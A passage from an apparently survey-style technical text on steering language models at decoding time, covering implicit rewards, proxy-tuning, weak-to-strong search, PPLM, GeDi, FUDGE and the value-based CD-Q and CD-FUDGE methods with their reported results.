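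r(x, y) = (1/λ) · log[π_ft(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

With this reward, the tilted distribution is π_ft itself. Every fine-tuned model is therefore the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective for some reward, called the implicit reward, even if its developers never used a reward model. The implicit reward covers everything fine-tuning changed, including tone and formatting as well as the qualities the developers wanted.

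The logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per token, so the implicit reward comes already divided among the tokens. Emulated fine-tuning takes this reward from a small pair of models and uses it to tilt a large one:

π(y | x) ∝ π_large(y | x) · π_small-ft(y | x) / π_small(y | x)

Sampling whole responses from this distribution would again require a sum over every possible response. Mitchell and colleagues instead rescale the probabilities at each token, which gives the proxy-tuning formula.

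The sum of the token terms is more than a running total of reward. Exact steering needs A(s), the average of exp(λ r) over the completions of a prefix s. Here exp(λ r) is the ratio for the whole response, which equals the ratio for the prefix times the ratio for the completion c. If the small untuned model writes the completions, the average of the second factor is

Σ π_small(c | s) · π_small-ft(c | s) / π_small(c | s) = Σ π_small-ft(c | s) = 1

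So A(s) equals the ratio for the prefix alone, and its logarithm gives the soft value of the prefix, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. In *Weak-to-Strong Search*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) credit this result to earlier work by Rafailov and others, and use it to argue that a tuned and an untuned model together provide both a reward and a value function.

The result holds for completions by the small untuned model. When a large model writes the completions, the average of the second factor is generally not 1, and tokenwise steering does not correct for the difference. For example, the small model may be unable to finish a proof from a first step that would be enough for the large model, and then the pair's score for that step is too low. The guide's implicit training distribution is the small model's, so the approximation should be best when the two untuned models tend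 to continue a text in similar ways.

Mitchell and colleagues used the method to study the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning separately. They combined small and large models from the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families and had GPT-4 judge answers to 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a forum for simple explanations. Adding the changes from small-scale fine-tuning to a large pretrained model gave nearly 70% of the factual accuracy gained by replacing the small chat model with the large one. The reverse combination, large-scale fine-tuning with a small pretrained model, mainly improved helpfulness. This agrees with the Llama 2 results, where the steered model's way of answering comes from the small pair and its knowledge from the large model. But GPT-4 is an imperfect judge of facts. It agreed with crowd workers on only 61% of answers, although a closer check of 30 disagreements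 found GPT-4 correct in 77% of them.

Implicit rewards can also be mixed. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model to be helpful and another to be harmless, both with DPO, and steered with a weighted average of the two rewards. Changing the weighting moved the output smoothly between the two aims without further training. Using a 70-billion-parameter base model improved the trade-off whether the weighting favored helpfulness or harmlessness.

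A milder form of truncation leaves an unlikely token in the vocabulary but does not let the contrast between the large and small untuned models change its probability. This made little difference to the number of factual errors per answer, which was 0.300 without the filter, 0.289 with a loose one and 0.352 with a stricter one. Unlikely tokens seem to be less of a problem at λ = 1 than at the higher strengths used in DExperts.

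### Ranking blocks of text with the same ratio

Since the log-ratio can score any unfinished text, it can also guide a search over blocks of tokens. In weak-to-strong search, the large model generates K continuations, each L tokens long, for each of W partial responses. The search scores all W × K extended texts by log π_small-ft − log π_small, keeps the best W, and repeats. The large model's distribution does not change. With W = 1 and no limit on block length, the procedure is best-of-N with the implicit reward.

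Zhou and colleagues compared the search with tokenwise emulated fine-tuning, using two GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters as the pair. Tokenwise steering was better at making film reviews positive when its strength was well chosen, but the search was better at summarising. Zhou and colleagues suggest that changing sentiment may take only a few different words, while a good summary depends on longer stretches of text.

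On AlpacaEval 2.0, an 805-prompt test of instruction-following, the pair was Zephyr 7B and its version from before preference training. The search raised Llama 3 70B Instruct's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9%, although Zephyr itself won only about 10% of comparisons. Tokenwise steering and best-of-N with the same number of samples gave limited gains or none. A weak model's preferences can therefore improve a stronger model, but the gain was modest given that the search generates many candidate blocks for every one it keeps.

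### Different vocabularies and restricted access

Like contrastive decoding, adding logits only works if all the models have the same vocabulary. Weak-to-strong search avoids this requirement by converting each sampled block to plain text and retokenizing it with the small models' vocabulary.

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem for tokenwise steering. Every token is a sequence of bytes, the units in which computers store text, and a byte has only 256 possible values. For each model, the method lists the valid token sequences that could have produced the text so far, including those whose last token extends past the end of the text. It groups these sequences by the byte that would come next and adds up the model's probabilities in each group. Each model can then predict the next byte, so the proxy-tuning formula can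 be applied to bytes instead of tokens. The method works with vocabularies built by byte-pair encoding, the most common kind.

Hayase and colleagues used two OLMo 2 models with about one billion parameters to steer the untuned Llama 3.1 8B:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | OLMo 2 1B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B, proxy-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate, %) | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K (% correct) | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
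| MMLU (% correct) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

On GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the combination was far better than either model alone. Much of the MMLU gain probably comes from learning to answer in the required form, because the untuned model's 27.8% is close to the 25% expected from guessing. On AlpacaEval, adding the larger model did not improve on the small one. Generation is slower than with tokens, because the program chooses each byte separately and an English token averages about 4.5 characters.

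Restricted access to the base model's probabilities is a harder problem. Liu, Sap and colleagues could obtain only the 100 most likely tokens at each step from OpenAI's GPT-3 Ada, but toxicity probability still fell from 0.515 to 0.111. When Liu, Han and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, the interface returned only the top five tokens and could not continue a partly written response, so they had to use multiple-choice questions with single-letter answers. With a small pair that included a model trained on recent news, accuracy on questions about current events rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. Weak-to-strong search needs only text from the base model, and it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 16.0% to 20.1%. Zhou and colleagues used blocks of 100 tokens to limit the cost, because the interface reprocesses the whole text for every new block.

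Running three models instead of one takes more computation, even when access is unrestricted. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) compares seven ways to transfer abilities between models and lists only proxy-tuning as lacking fixed compute. Liu, Han and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 2.4 times for the 13-billion-parameter model and 1.5 times for the 70-billion-parameter one when the models ran one after another. Running them at the same time on three GPUs removed most of the delay but not the extra computation. Mitchell and colleagues used the drafting technique that also speeds up contrastive decoding, with the small tuned model as the draft model, and made generation up to 2.5 times as fast.

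### Transferring long reasoning

Researchers have since used the formula to transfer reasoning skills, which are expensive to train into a large model. In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) first checked how much reinforcement learning changes a model's choice of tokens. They passed 50 mathematical solutions written by a reinforcement-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B through the base model, one token at a time. At 95% of positions, the base model's most probable next token was the one in the solution. The exceptions were mainly tokens that begin a check, a correction or a different approach. If reinforcement learning changes so few choices, and changes the same kind in models of every size, then the changes a small model learns should also work for a large one.

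The results depended on the size of the small models. On MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, Qwen2.5-32B scored 68.6% alone, 73.7% with a pair of 1.5-billion-parameter models, 79.0% with a 7-billion-parameter pair and 80.7% with a 14-billion-parameter pair. Training it directly with reinforcement learning gave 81.3%. The 1.5-billion-parameter pair was also at a disadvantage because its training had used a different prompt. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, the largest pair raised accuracy from 3.3% to 18.3%, well below the 27.6% from direct training. The two 14-billion-parameter models together have almost as many parameters as the base model.

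In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) again used Qwen2.5-32B as the base model and steered it with a small expert, a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on long solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The steered model began to backtrack and check its work, which the base model hardly ever did. Average accuracy on six tests of mathematics, science and programming rose from 35.0% to 42.5%, while the small expert alone scored 33.1%. A 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned in full on the same kind of solutions scored 60.2%, so steering closed about 30% of the gap between the base model and full fine-tuning. Steering reduced speed from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second.

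The same guide also worked across model families. Zhang and colleagues matched each token to the most similarly spelled one in the other vocabulary, which is cruder than working with bytes but only has to be done once. With this matching, the guide raised EXAONE-3.5-32B's accuracy on MATH500 by 25.9 percentage points.

They then trained the guide further, to correct the large model's mistakes. Both models answered the same mathematics questions, and Zhang and colleagues collected 10,000 pairs in which one was right and the other wrong. DPO on these pairs taught the small model to prefer the correct answer, whichever model had written it. They also tried other training sets of the same size, and compared the steered model's accuracy on the AMC 2023 competition:

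| Further training of the guide | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 62.2 |
| Pairs in which either model is right and the other wrong | 63.7 |
| Right and wrong answers by the small model only | 58.8 |
| Only pairs in which the small model is right | 57.2 |
| Only pairs in which the large model is right | 51.9 |
| Imitating the large model's correct answers | 44.7 |

Without steering, the large model scored 57.2%. The gain from the best training set is small enough to be chance, but the losses from some of the others are large. Training the small model only on its own answers made it a worse guide than no further training did. Training it to imitate the large model's short solutions was worse still, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the loss of the long reasoning that made the small model useful. The mixed training set contained only mathematics, and on programming problems the guide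 trained on it did slightly worse (52.4%) than the original guide (54.1%).

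## FUDGE: a classifier that predicts how an unfinished text will end

Contrastive decoding, DExperts and proxy-tuning compute the guide's score from the probabilities of language models. Developers can set a goal more directly with a classifier. They collect texts with and without some attribute, such as formality or positive sentiment, and train a model to output the probability that a text has it. The hard part is using that probability to choose a single token. PPLM and GeDi, both published shortly before FUDGE, solve this in quite different ways.

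### PPLM: changing the base model's activations

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, left the base model's weights alone but changed its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. A transformer stores key and value vectors for every token it has processed, and its next prediction depends on the earlier tokens only through this store, H. For each new token, PPLM takes three steps:

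1. It runs the base model, and a classifier estimates the probability of the attribute a from the model's activations.
2. It computes the gradient of log P(a | H), which is the direction in which a shift of the stored vectors raises that probability fastest, and moves H a small distance that way. It does this 3 to 10 times.
3. It runs the base model again with the shifted H and samples the next token from the new probabilities.

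If nothing limits the shifts, the text soon scores well on the classifier but makes little sense. PPLM therefore includes a KL penalty in the gradient steps and samples from a blend of the shifted and original distributions, p_shifted^g × p_original^(1−g), with g between 0.8 and 0.95.

The classifier can be very small. The sentiment classifier was a single layer with about a thousand parameters per attribute, trained on labelled film reviews. The topic classifier was only a list of words, and its score was the logarithm of the probability that the next word would be on the list.

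With a 345-million-parameter GPT-2, the gradient steps raised the share of texts that readers judged on topic from 11.1% to 46.9%. For sentiment, they raised the success rate from 19.3% to 39.6%, but fluency fell from 3.5 to 2.8 on a five-point scale. Sampling several unsteered texts and keeping the one the classifier scored highest reached a similar success rate, 41.5%, with no loss of fluency. Combining the two techniques raised the success rate to 73.7%.

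PPLM needs access to the model's internals, and its repeated passes make it slow. Each gradient step also optimizes the text only as far as the next token.

### GeDi: class probabilities from a language model

Running a classifier separately on every token in the vocabulary is impractical. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) avoided this with a class-conditional language model. Each training text starts with a code for its class, such as "positive" or "negative", and the model learns to predict the tokens that follow.

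To steer, GeDi runs this model twice on the same prefix s, once after the code for the desired class c and once after the code for the opposite class c̄. Each run gives a probability for every possible next token z. If both classes are equally common, Bayes' rule turns these into class probabilities:

P(c | s, z) = P(s, z | c) / [P(s, z | c) + P(s, z | c̄)]

Here P(s, z | c) is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens so far, including z, after the code c. If the prefix is equally probable under both codes, and "delightful" has a probability of 0.004 after the positive code and 0.001 after the negative one, its class probability is 0.004 / 0.005, or 0.8. As in DExperts, effects that are the same on both sides cancel out. For example, a guide trained on film reviews makes "cinematic" likely after both codes, so its class probability is only about 0.5.

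GeDi multiplies the base model's probability for each token by P(c | s, z)^λ, with λ above 1, then removes tokens with low class probabilities. It also divides the log-probabilities in Bayes' rule by the number of tokens so far, which made steering more reliable for texts of varying length. Class-conditional models tend to be weaker classifiers than models trained to classify, so Krause and colleagues added a classification loss to the usual next-token loss.

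A guide model with 345 million parameters steered GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion. Generation took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 without steering and 3.116 with PPLM. When a class-conditional model trained on film reviews generated positive text directly from the openings of book chapters, readers took the output for a film review 61% of the time. When the same model only guided GPT-2 XL, readers did so 2% of the time and still rated the text as more positive than unsteered output.

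Without the division by length, and with a perfect class-conditional model, GeDi's score would be the share of training texts beginning with s and z that belong to class c. This is already a prediction about complete texts, but the model has to learn to generate text in order to make it. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) illustrates the difference with a trivial attribute, whether a text's first word is "The". A classifier only needs to learn how often that happens and then output 0 or 1 once the first word is given, while a class-conditional model also has to learn the distribution of all the text that follows.

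### The Bayes factorisation

FUDGE, short for "future discriminators for generation", uses a classifier and adjusts only the base model's output probabilities. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, start from the distribution they want, which is the base model's own distribution restricted to texts with attribute a. By the definition of conditional probability, the chance that token z comes next in such a text is

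P(z | s, a) = P(z, a | s) / P(a | s) = π_ref(z | s) · P(a | s, z) / P(a | s)

The divisor P(a | s) is the same for every candidate token, which leaves

P(z | s, a) ∝ π_ref(z | s) · P(a | s, z)

The base model supplies the first factor and the classifier estimates the second.

P(a | s, z) is the probability that the complete text will have the attribute, not that the text so far has it. This is the "chance of a good ending" from the earlier three-token example. If the classifier estimated it exactly, steering would be exact too. Multiplying the ratios P(a | s, z) / P(a | s) over a whole response cancels the intermediate terms and leaves P(a | complete text) / P(a | prompt), which is the correction Bayes' rule requires for the complete text.

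Two outputs from Yang and Klein's paper show how predicting the rest of a text affects FUDGE's word choices. In a text steered towards space, FUDGE generated "mysterious ship", which led to "Earth", a word on the list of space words, although "ship" itself was not listed. In another example, a line of verse had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. "Clear" would have been grammatical after the seventh syllable, but FUDGE generated "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth.

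### One labelled text, many training examples

To train the classifier, Yang and Klein cut each labelled text after every token and give all the resulting prefixes the label of the complete text. A text of n tokens becomes n training examples. Take a formal sentence, "Could you kindly reply", and an informal one, "Could you hurry up", and treat each word as a token. These are the prefixes up to the third word:

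| Prefix | Label from the formal text | Label from the informal text | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Could you | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Could you kindly | 1 | – | 1 |
| Could you hurry | – | 0 | 0 |

With enough texts, the contradictory labels on the first two prefixes let the classifier learn how often such beginnings lead to the attribute. The training loss for a prefix with label y and predicted probability p is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. Averaged over texts with the same beginning, it is lowest when p equals the share of them that have the attribute. Nobody has to label unfinished text or sample extra completions, because each training text serves as a completion of each of its own prefixes. FUDGE training is therefore a form of value estimation, which CD-FUDGE extends to general rewards.

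A classifier trained only on whole texts has the same weakness as an ordinary reward model. It would probably rate "I expected to hate this film" as negative, although many reviews that begin this way go on to praise the film.

FUDGE has to run its classifier on each candidate token, so Yang and Klein used small recurrent networks and scored only the base model's 200 most probable tokens. In their topic experiment, scoring 100 tokens instead lowered the main success measure from 0.59 to 0.54, and scoring 400 raised it only to 0.61.

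### Completing Shakespeare's couplets

In the most demanding test, the base model, GPT-2 Medium, received the first line of the closing couplet of each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had to write the second. The new line had to be in iambic pentameter (ten syllables, alternately unstressed and stressed), rhyme with the first and finish a sentence. A rule-based program checked all three conditions.

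Yang and Klein sampled 10 million texts from GPT-2 Medium, took passages of roughly 10 to 30 syllables and removed up to ten syllables from the end of each. They trained three predictors on these prefixes. The first estimates whether the completed passage will be in iambic metre. The second also receives a rhyme sound and the number of syllables left, and estimates whether the passage will end on that sound. The third receives the number of syllables left and estimates whether a sentence will end there. During generation, FUDGE adds the three predictors' log-probabilities to GPT-2's logits and samples from the ten most probable tokens.

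The fine-tuned model in the comparison learned from similar passages, each labelled with its metre, rhyme sound and sentence ending. PPLM used gradients from its own versions of the three predictors.

| Method | Success | Grammar score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, unsteered | 0 | 0.52 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium | 0.21 | 0.44 | 55.8 |
| PPLM | 0 | 0.54 | 60.8 |
| FUDGE | 0.44 | 0.44 | 70.9 |
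| Shakespeare | 0.45 | 0.29 | 333.8 |

FUDGE succeeded about twice as often as fine-tuning, with the same grammar score but higher perplexity. Some loss of fluency is unavoidable because GPT-2 rarely generates such lines on its own. Shakespeare's own lines score low because the checker rejects loose rhymes and archaic pronunciations, and because the fluency measures suit modern prose.

PPLM's metre and rhyme predictors, which read the language model's last hidden layer, were very poor. Yang and Klein suspect that this layer does not hold the sounds of words in an accessible form. FUDGE's predictors read the text itself. Yang and Klein acknowledge that a program forbidding any word that breaks the metre or rhyme could achieve perfect success on this task. They did not use one because such rules do not exist for attributes like topic or formality.

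### Topics and formal translation

To test topic control, Yang and Klein generated 420 texts of 80 tokens using PPLM's seven word lists and 20 text openings. A classifier estimates the probability that a given word will appear later in the text. FUDGE averages the log-probabilities over the words on the list and multiplies the average by 4, the number of listed words the text should contain. To check whether the texts did more than copy listed words, Yang and Klein counted how many different words from a held-out list of related words appeared in each text. The average was 0.22 for unsteered GPT-2, 0.28 after fine-tuning, 0.48 for PPLM and 0.59 for FUDGE. Readers who compared FUDGE with PPLM judged 74% of FUDGE's texts and 45% of PPLM's to be on topic, and found FUDGE's slightly more fluent. FUDGE took 15 minutes to generate the full set, while PPLM took a few hours.

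A simpler method that raises the logits of the listed words by a fixed amount scored 0.14, which was lower than the unsteered model, because it often repeated the same few words. It directly favors only the listed words, whereas FUDGE raises the probability of any token that makes a topic word likely later. Raising the multiplier from 4 to 8 increased FUDGE's score to 0.76 but also increased perplexity from 40.7 to 56.5.

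The gains were much smaller in the translation experiment, which turned informal, disjointed Spanish conversation into more formal English. When applied to a translation model that had not been trained on such conversations, FUDGE raised the average probability of formality, as estimated by a separate classifier, from 0.45 to 0.51. BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, rose from 17.0 to 18.0. Rewriting the finished translations with a style-transfer model raised the formality score to 0.96, but BLEU fell to 7.9 because much of the meaning was lost.

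### Adding the scores of several predictors

Adding log-probabilities is the same as multiplying probabilities, which is only correct if the attributes are independent given the prefix. Suppose that after one candidate token, half of the possible completions both rhyme and finish a sentence, and the other half do neither. After a different candidate, half rhyme and the other half finish a sentence, but none do both. Each predictor gives 0.5 for either token, so the product is 0.25 for both. The true probability of meeting both conditions is 0.5 for the first token and 0 for the second.

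However, the assumption has a large practical benefit because it allows a separate predictor for each condition. Yang and Klein's training set contained essentially no correct couplets, so a single predictor for metre, rhyme and sentence endings together would have had almost no positive examples. Each condition is common enough to learn separately.

Zhang, Glass and He (2022), in *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation*, compared separate and joint predictors for GPT-2. They controlled the topic and length of news articles, and the sentiment and length of reviews. The joint predictor reads a written instruction and estimates whether the text will satisfy all of it. These are the shares of texts that met both conditions:

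| Guide | News | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Separate predictors that choose among all the options | 0.880 | 0.564 |
| Separate yes-or-no predictors for each option | 0.918 | 0.805 |
| One joint predictor | 0.914 | 0.640 |

Both kinds of separate predictor assume independence, but the yes-or-no kind did at least as well as the joint predictor, so this assumption was not the main source of error here. When the joint predictor's training data left out the combinations used in the test, its success fell from 0.914 to 0.548 on news and from 0.640 to 0.046 on reviews. Separate predictors do not need examples of a combination, although the researchers did not test them without such examples.

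### Which texts the classifier learns from

P(a | s, z) is the chance that the base model's completion has the attribute, so the base model should generate the training completions. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) make this explicit when they write out FUDGE's loss in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. The prefixes may come from any source.

The couplet and topic experiments met this condition because GPT-2 wrote all the training text, but the translation experiment did not. Its classifier learned from human-written sentences about entertainment and music, so it estimated how often a human sentence with a given beginning turns out to be formal. A translation model may continue the same words differently. This could have contributed to the small gain, but Yang and Klein did not train a second classifier on the model's own translations to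 check.

Even when its completions are right, the training text contains few of the prefixes that steering makes more likely, such as nine syllables of regular metre that set up a rhyme. Yang and Klein state that FUDGE can't guarantee the attribute, because the classifier is approximate and the search covers only 200 candidate tokens at each step.

The estimates are even harder to make when the attribute is rare. If only one completion in 10,000 has the attribute, a million training texts contain about 100 positive examples, spread over many different beginnings. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, argue that such a classifier has to learn implicitly what the base model is likely to write next, which is difficult to train reliably. They instead approximate the base model with a hidden Markov model, in which each token depends only on a hidden state and each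 state depends only on the previous one. Their classifier gives every word in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights of all the words in the text.

Because both parts break down into one factor per token, a single backward calculation gives, for each hidden state, the exact average of the classifier's output over all possible futures. TRACE computes these averages once and looks them up during generation, which adds about 10% to generation time. A new attribute needs only new word weights, which took about three seconds for each of 76 characters. In detoxification, TRACE outperformed both GeDi and FUDGE. Its classifier ignores word order, though, so it cannot account for "not" reversing the meaning of the next word.

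### Simpler conversation for language learners

Wang and colleagues still include FUDGE in their 2026 survey of decoding methods, and researchers have applied it to much larger models than GPT-2. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch, 2025) used it to make Qwen2.5-72B converse in Japanese that beginners could follow. For the classifier, the researchers fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small text-classification model, on web sentences labelled with one of five difficulty levels. They gave each prefix the level of its full sentence.

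At each step, the classifier scores the base model's 50 most probable tokens. Jin and colleagues then average the base model's logits, u, with the classifier's, v, giving the classifier a weight of 0.8. This departs from the Bayes factorisation. Since 0.2u + 0.8v = 0.2(u + 4v), the average is equivalent to using a guidance strength of 4 and then a temperature of 5, which flattens the base model's preferences considerably. The restriction to 50 tokens probably kept the text fluent, as Jin and colleagues also suspect.

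Six students of Japanese, most of them beginners, each had a six-turn spoken conversation with every version of the chatbot. They understood 39.4% of the responses when a simple prompt asked for beginner-level language, and 58.3% with a detailed prompt. Generating five responses and keeping the easiest also reached 58.3%, while FUDGE reached 83.3%. FUDGE's responses seemed about as natural as those of the five-response method. With prompts alone, the language became harder as the conversation went on, but with FUDGE its difficulty stayed steady.

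Six people are too few to measure the benefit precisely. In a larger set of simulated conversations, the share of words above the target level fell only from 15.7% with the simple prompt to 13.3% with FUDGE at the same weight. A weight of 0.9 reduced it to 11.9%, but fluency dropped quickly at higher weights.

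## CD-Q and CD-FUDGE: scoring tokens or whole blocks with a value function

FUDGE suits goals that a finished text either meets or misses, but most reward models output a number on a continuous scale. Mudgal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research extended the approach to these rewards in an ICML 2024 paper. Their prefix scorer is a transformer that predicts the value of a prefix, which is the average final reward when the base model writes the rest. They trained it by two methods, CD-FUDGE and CD-Q, where "CD" stands for "controlled decoding". The same scorer can adjust the probability of every token or choose between sampled blocks of text.

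### The tokenwise rule

Let V(s) be the mean value of prefix s. Adding a token z changes the expected reward from V(s) to V(s, z). For each prefix, the method looks for the next-token distribution π that maximises

λ · Σ π(z | s) · [V(s, z) − V(s)] − KL(π(· | s) ‖ π_ref(· | s))

The sum is called the advantage. It is the average gain in expected reward from drawing the next token from π instead of from the base model, and for the base model itself it is zero. The algebra that produced the tilted distribution for whole responses also works for one token, and the unique solution is

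π(z | s) ∝ π_ref(z | s) · exp(λ V(s, z))

This is the general rule for tokenwise steering with the mean value as the score. The objective accounts for steering only at the next token. V(s, z) is defined as if the unsteered base model wrote everything after z, but the guide keeps steering. Later researchers have questioned the mean value as a target for this reason.

In the earlier three-token example, suppose that a good ending has a reward of 1 and a bad one a reward of 0. The mean value is then simply the chance of a good ending:

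| Next token | Base probability | Mean value | New probability, λ = 1 | New probability, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

FUDGE multiplies the base probabilities by the chances themselves, which gives 0.13, 0.39 and 0.47. The mean-value rule changes the base probabilities less at λ = 1, and it never rules a token out. It lowers the probability of a token that always leads to a bad ending by only a factor of e^λ relative to one that always leads to a good ending.

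### Two ways to train the scorer

CD-FUDGE labels prefixes in the same way as FUDGE. The base model writes complete responses, the reward model scores them, and every prefix of a response gets the final reward as its target. With V_θ for the scorer's prediction and y_≤t for the first t tokens of response y, the loss is

½ Σ_t [V_θ(x, y_≤t) − r(x, y)]²

As with FUDGE's loss, the best prediction is the average of the targets, which here is the mean value. But each target is noisy. The prefix in the example has a mean value of 0.38, while any one rollout gives it a target of 1 or 0. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) criticises this kind of loss for using the reward of one observed continuation when the value is an average over all possible continuations.

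CD-Q takes its targets from the Bellman identity, a basic equation of reinforcement learning:

V(s) = Σ π_ref(z | s) · V(s, z)

The expected reward before the next token is the average of the expected rewards after it, weighted by the base model's probabilities. In the example, 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.38. CD-Q computes the scorer's output for every one-token extension of a prefix, averages these scores with the same weights, and uses the result as the training target for the prefix. Only a complete response has its actual reward as the target, so information about the reward has to spread backwards from the ends of responses during training. The scorer computes scores for all possible next tokens in one pass, as a language model does with logits.

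This scheme's weakness is that the scorer's own errors enter its targets. If its ratings for the three extensions were 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the target would be 0.47 instead of 0.38. An untrained scorer's ratings are worthless, so Mudgal and colleagues suggest starting with CD-FUDGE's targets and switching to CD-Q's after some iterations.

CD-Q can also learn from text that the base model did not write. Such text would give both CD-FUDGE and FUDGE the wrong targets. CD-Q's target averages over the base model's choices for the next token, regardless of which token actually came next. Training therefore requires the base model's probabilities and a reward for each complete response in the data. When an extension does not occur in the data, the scorer can rate it only by generalising from similar text.

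Mudgal and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for CD-FUDGE. When the base model writes the training responses, the gradient of the loss on average equals the gradient of an ideal loss whose targets are the exact mean values. Under further conditions, stochastic gradient descent then reaches the weights that minimise the ideal loss. The most demanding condition is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality, which requires the gradient to be large wherever the loss is far above its minimum, so that training cannot stall at a poor solution. The theorem assumes this inequality and does not show that it holds for transformers.

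Even with the best weights, the scorer gives the exact mean value only if its network can represent it. The ideal loss also covers only prefixes that the base model writes, so the scorer may be inaccurate on prefixes that steering makes common. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) addresses this by collecting a second round of training data from the steered model.

The theory behind CD-Q is weaker. For its convergence, the paper cites *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (Wang and Ueda, 2021), which studies DQN, the game-playing algorithm that inspired CD-Q. Wang and Ueda found that DQN can diverge in realistic settings, and they guarantee convergence only for a modified version.

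### Choosing between blocks

The blockwise method works like weak-to-strong search with a single partial response, except that the prefix scorer ranks the candidates. The base model samples K continuations of the current prefix, each M tokens long, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. It repeats this until the block it keeps ends the response.

The scorer needs no extra training to score whole blocks, and K replaces λ as the setting for steering strength. When K equals N, the base model generates about as much text as in best-of-N, but a chatbot can show its first words after M tokens instead of waiting for K complete responses.

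*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* bounds how far blockwise selection moves from the base model:

KL ≤ (average number of blocks) × [log K − (K − 1)/K]

The bracketed term is the bound for a single best-of-K choice, and the divergences of successive blocks add up. For K = 6 the term is about 0.96, so a three-block response has a divergence of at most 2.88. The bound for best-of-50 is almost the same, 2.93, but best-of-50 generates 150 blocks of text, while the blockwise method generates 18.

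The saving comes from combining choices, since six options at each of three steps make 216 possible sequences of blocks. If each block contributed to the reward independently, keeping the best one at every step would find the best of all 216. In practice, blocks depend on earlier ones and the program never generates most of the combinations, so the benefit is smaller.

The bound can be loose. If a model has only two possible outputs, both equally likely, the true divergence of best-of-N never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is more accurate when repeated samples are almost never identical, which happens more often with blocks of 32 tokens than with blocks of one or two. Mudgal and colleagues used the formula to plot their blockwise results, so their graphs may overstate how far these methods moved from the base model.

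### Results on length and on human preferences

The base model and the scorers were all versions of PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, and M was 32. For each method, Mudgal and colleagues varied the strength and plotted the reward, or the win rate over the base model, against the KL divergence.

The first experiment used a reward that involves no human judgement, the logarithm of a reply's length as a fraction of 1,024 tokens. On Reddit conversations, blockwise CD-Q matched best-of-N's reward at a given divergence with far fewer samples (K = 6 did as well as best-of-50). These two methods had the best trade-off between reward and divergence. Tokenwise CD-Q and CD-FUDGE did less well but still beat PPO, even though PPO changes the model's weights.

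Blockwise CD-FUDGE performed much worse than blockwise CD-Q. To see why, Mudgal and colleagues had both scorers predict the length of complete replies from the test set. CD-Q's predictions followed the true lengths much more closely, especially when comparing one reply with another. CD-FUDGE's were noisy, which the researchers suspect explains its poor blockwise result. Both methods use the actual length as the training target for a complete reply, so the extra noise presumably comes from the contradictory targets that CD-FUDGE gives to earlier prefixes.

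Steering toward human preferences was harder. The reward model was trained on a public Anthropic dataset of human comparisons of replies for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the much larger PaLM 2-L judged the steered replies against unsteered ones. Tokenwise steering helped only a little. Blockwise selection helped much more, but with either scorer it still fell short of best-of-N.

The scorers' accuracy accounts for at least part of this shortfall. On pairs of complete responses from the test set, both scorers gave the human-preferred response the higher score about 63% of the time, compared with about 71% for the reward model. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the scorers' advantage over chance was only about three-fifths of the reward model's, even on finished text. Best-of-N avoids this loss because it uses the reward model itself.

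An earlier version of the paper tested safety alone, on 500 pairs. The reward model's accuracy was 69.6%, CD-FUDGE's 62.6% and CD-Q's 58.8%, so CD-Q's clear lead in predicting length did not carry over to predicting human preferences. Mudgal and colleagues think noise in the preference data probably caused the scorers' low accuracy, and they call for training methods that handle this noise better.

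### Block size

Other researchers have also found that blocks work well, though at very different lengths. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) steered with several value functions at once and measured the lowest of the rewards on 1,024 prompts from the Anthropic dataset. Choosing among four 16-token blocks at each step scored higher than best-of-16 with responses of up to 256 tokens. It took about a quarter as much sampling, but the two methods were not held to the same KL divergence. By the formula above, the limit on that divergence is 1.8 for best-of-16 and about 10.2 for 16 blocks at K = 4, so the blockwise text may have moved much further from the base model.

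Very short blocks can also work well. In pilot experiments by Liu, Li and colleagues, steering in blocks of two or four tokens yielded at least as much reward as steering token by token. Steering token by token took 2.7 to 4.4 times as long as steering in blocks of four.

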